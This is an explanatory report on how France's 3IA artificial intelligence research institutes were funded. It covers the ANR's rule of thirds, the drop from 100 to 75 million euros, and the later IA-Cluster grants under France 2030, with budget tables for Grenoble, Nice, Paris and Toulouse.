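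## How the institutes were financed

In its July 2018 rules, ANR limited the national AI programme's contribution to a third of an institute's budget. It asked universities and public research bodies for at least a third, and companies for at least another third. ANR excluded grants that researchers won in ordinary French or European competitions from the calculation, so a site couldn't use them to fill its share.

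Few sites could have raised a third of their budget from companies in nine weeks, so the ANR set a lower entry condition. Companies had to commit at least 20 per cent of the budget by the time of the application, with 33 per cent as a "realistic" target after three years. The state's share had a ceiling, so the public partners had to make up the difference in the meantime. With 20 per cent from companies and 33 per cent from the state, they had to cover about 47 per cent, which meant 7 million euros a year instead of 5 million for an institute with an annual budget of 15 million.

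### What counted as a contribution

The partners could provide much of the public share from resources they already had, which made it easier to raise. Besides paying cash, they could lend a technical platform or assign staff to the institute's projects. A professor who gave half their time to the institute presumably contributed half a salary that the university was already paying.

Companies could also contribute in kind. In its clarification note, ANR required these contributions to relate directly to the project and to have a value that an auditor could trace and check. Each institute had to account every year for its partners' contributions and its use of the grant. Neither companies nor for-profit schools could receive any of the grant.

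The ANR also excluded money from local authorities, which candidates could mention only for information. This was a real restriction, because French regions and cities often fund university research and helped to pay for the individual chairs outside the institutes. In April 2021, however, Precioso, the ANR's AI lead, told deputies that the public third came from public institutions "and possibly" local authorities, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 62* (2021). Either the state had relaxed the rule by then or he was simplifying.

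### How the state paid its third

The state paid part of the cost of the chairs and topped up company contributions, up to a cap. The call gave neither the top-up rate nor the cap. The ANR promised to allocate a significant part of each budget at the outset, so that the institutes could plan, and to set the amount according to each site's potential.

The top-up gave institutes a good reason to seek company partners and keep careful records, but it also made their income hard to predict. In the spring of 2023, Philippe Pradal, a deputy from the Alpes-Maritimes, the department around Nice, told the government that the top-up could vary considerably from year to year, depending on which company contributions the ANR accepted (Assemblée nationale, *Modèle économique 3IA Côte d'Azur*). An institute that lost a company could therefore lose some state money too.

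### From 100 million euros to 75 million

In July 2018 the French government announced 100 million euros for the institutes up to 2022, half of it from the PIA3 research programme. In April 2019 it announced a minimum of 75 million, all from PIA3. The ANR's annual report for 2019, in the chapter *Artificial intelligence, a priority development*, gave the combined grant as 74.5 million. PIA3's contribution had grown by half, but the April announcement no longer included the 50 million from other sources. It did not mention the earlier total either, and there seems to be no public explanation for the difference.

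The state had planned for four or five institutes and chose four, which may explain most of the drop from 100 million euros to 75 million. If the 100 million was meant for five institutes, at an average of 20 million each, four would have cost 80 million. The state may also have kept some money back, since it described the 75 million as a minimum and Precioso said that the institutes could receive more if the jury found that they had met their objectives. Neither guess explains why the ministry's own contribution disappeared.

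The government also cited total funding of at least 225 million euros. This figure applies the rule of thirds to the state's grant of 75 million, with at least as much coming from public partners and at least as much again from companies. Divided among four institutes over four years, the total is about 14 million a year each, near the middle of the call's indicative range of 10 to 20 million. The state's share was about 4.7 million a year per institute.

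The trade news site ActuIA reported that by the institutes' first review in late 2021, their total budget had grown to 251.5 million euros and they had 168 partner companies. If the state grant was still about 75 million, the partners were providing 70 per cent of the budget, slightly more than the required two thirds. But the budget included staff time and equipment as well as cash, so an institute could not spend all of it freely.

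### The sums in Grenoble and Nice

The figures from two of the institutes are fairly close to the national average. A booklet from MIAI gives a provisional budget of about 65 million euros over four years, divided among the state, academic partners and businesses. The Nice institute's initial forecast was 50 million, which rose to 51.5 million in late 2021 when SKEMA, a business school, joined.

| | Budget over four years | Budget per year | From companies | Company share |
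|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the four, at the minimum | €56.3m | €14.1m | €18.8m | 33% |
| MIAI, Grenoble | about €65m | about €16.3m | €23.2m | about 36% |
| 3IA Côte d'Azur, Nice | €51.5m | €12.9m | €14.5m | 28% |

The figure for company funding in Grenoble assumes that its 55 companies kept contributing a combined 5.8 million euros a year for all four years. On that assumption, MIAI met the 33 per cent target from the beginning. Nice exceeded the entry condition but fell short of the target if only the contracts that Pradal cited are counted. *Clusters IA* (2024), from the news agency AEF info, put company investment in Nice at nearly 16 million euros for 2019 to 2023, or about 31 per cent of the same budget.

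AEF info also reported that Nice received 19 million euros from the state in those years. That figure probably includes an increase of 3 million in 2022, so the original grant would have been about 16 million, just under a third of the first budget, as the rule required. Under the same rule, Grenoble could have received at most about 22 million. If it received that much, Paris and Toulouse received roughly 37 million between them.

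### A late start and a good review

The institutes worked for ten months, from September 2019 to July 2020, before finalising their agreements with the state. Precioso blamed the delay on the complexity of the new scheme and the variety of partners in each institute. The ANR was to set the payment schedule in those agreements, so until then the institutes presumably relied mostly on their partners for money.

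The Cour des comptes probably dates the institutes' real start to 2021 because researchers could begin work under a new name in 2019, but hiring and signing contracts with companies took another year or more, much of it during the pandemic. If the auditors are right, the institutes had only about three years of normal operation before their first funding ended in December 2023.

The pandemic also hurt some of the companies that had promised money. Before the three years were up, the state responded by relaxing certain conditions, including the most demanding part of the rule of thirds, which required industry to provide 33 per cent of the budget with a set proportion in cash. Precioso said this changed the timetable for the targets more than the size of the institutes.

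The government had said when it awarded the label that the jury would evaluate the institutes after two years and that their funding might change as a result. The institutes were to summarise their first two years of work in autumn 2021, and the jury met in spring 2022. According to Pradal, the jury was extremely positive about all four and recommended a larger budget for them. That summer the ANR notified Nice of an extra 3 million euros, an increase of nearly a fifth on its grant of 16 million.

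The review therefore increased at least one grant, though modestly. If the other three institutes had received the same increase, the state's total would have risen to about 87 million, still well short of the original 100 million. The money also came late, with less than a year and a half of the initial funding left.

By then the institutes' more pressing problem was that nobody had told them what would happen after 2023. Nice began creating new chairs and renewing old ones in early 2023 without knowing whether state funding would continue. Pradal warned that universities and companies could not commit to hiring and budgets without a multi-year guarantee. Sarah El Haïry, the secretary of state for youth, replied for the government in early May that funding for all four would continue without a break, on terms to be settled in the following weeks. The successor call opened six weeks later.

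In April 2023 the Cour des comptes criticised the institutes' short funding horizon. It compared them unfavourably with similar centres in Germany and argued that four years was too short for the money to have a leverage effect. The scheme depended on that effect, because the rule of thirds relied on state money to attract money from others. A doctoral student needs at least three years, so a company deciding whether to pay for one has good reason to ask whether the institute will still exist at the end.

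### The IA-Cluster money

The state first planned to correct this. It set aside 500 million euros over seven years for the IA-Clusters, the same length of support that Villani had asked for in 2018. During the evaluation it cut the budget to 360 million and the duration to five years, as ANR's *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt IA Cluster* records. The annual amount hardly changed: 500 million over seven years is about 71 million a year, and 360 million over five is 72 million. What the clusters lost was time, which the auditors had said the institutes lacked. (The Cour des comptes puts the cut in their funding at 20 per cent, although the ANR's two totals give 28.)

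The money came from France 2030, a state investment plan of 54 billion euros announced in October 2021. The nine institutes received 360 million euros, of which 185 million went to the four former 3IA and 175 million to the five new ones. The table shows the grants listed in the French government's *France 2030* (2024) alongside the Cour des comptes' figures for private co-financing.

| Former 3IA | IA-Cluster grant | Grant per year | Private co-financing |
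|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIRIE, Paris | €75m | €15m | 33% |
| MIAI, Grenoble | €70m | €14m | 36% |
| ANITI, Toulouse | €20m | €4m | 20% |
| 3IA Côte d'Azur, Nice | €20m | €4m | 222% |

The state was no longer funding four institutes of similar size. Toulouse, which shared the top grade with Paris in 2018, now received less than a third of Grenoble's grant. Nice would get less per year than before, and its executive director, Diana Sebbar, told AEF info that the institute had to rework its economic model. Grenoble's institute, MIAI, had asked for nearly 100 million. If that request covered the original seven years, as seems likely, Grenoble's annual amount stayed almost the same. The money also had to cover two more universities, Clermont Auvergne and Savoie Mont-Blanc.

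The 222 per cent for Nice can't be a share of the budget as printed, since companies can't provide more than the whole. The auditors also list 220 per cent for Paris-Saclay's DATAIA, while the other newcomers lie between 42 and 48 per cent. Two decimal points may be missing, which would give 22.2 and 22.0 per cent. Or the figures may compare company money with the state grant. Nice expected 75 million euros from companies over seven years and had a state grant of 20 million, so a ratio well above 100 per cent is quite possible. If the whole column is calculated this way, the 33 per cent for Paris means that companies there promised one euro for every three from the state, whereas the rule of thirds had required them to match the state's contribution.

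The Cour des comptes concludes that private co-financing exceeded expectations, because most clusters were well above the 20 per cent minimum in the new call, though Toulouse only just reached it. That minimum was the same as the 2018 entry condition, so the Cour was measuring the clusters against the easier of the two old requirements.

The state first announced the cluster scheme in November 2021 but did not commit the funds until November 2024. The auditors attribute the three-year delay to the complicated management of France 2030, to ministers' habit of saving confirmations for annual events such as the VivaTech trade fair, and partly to careful checking of the projects. Bridging funds kept the four 3IA running in the meantime. By 30 June 2025 the state had paid out 61.2 million of the 360 million euros, about 17 per cent.
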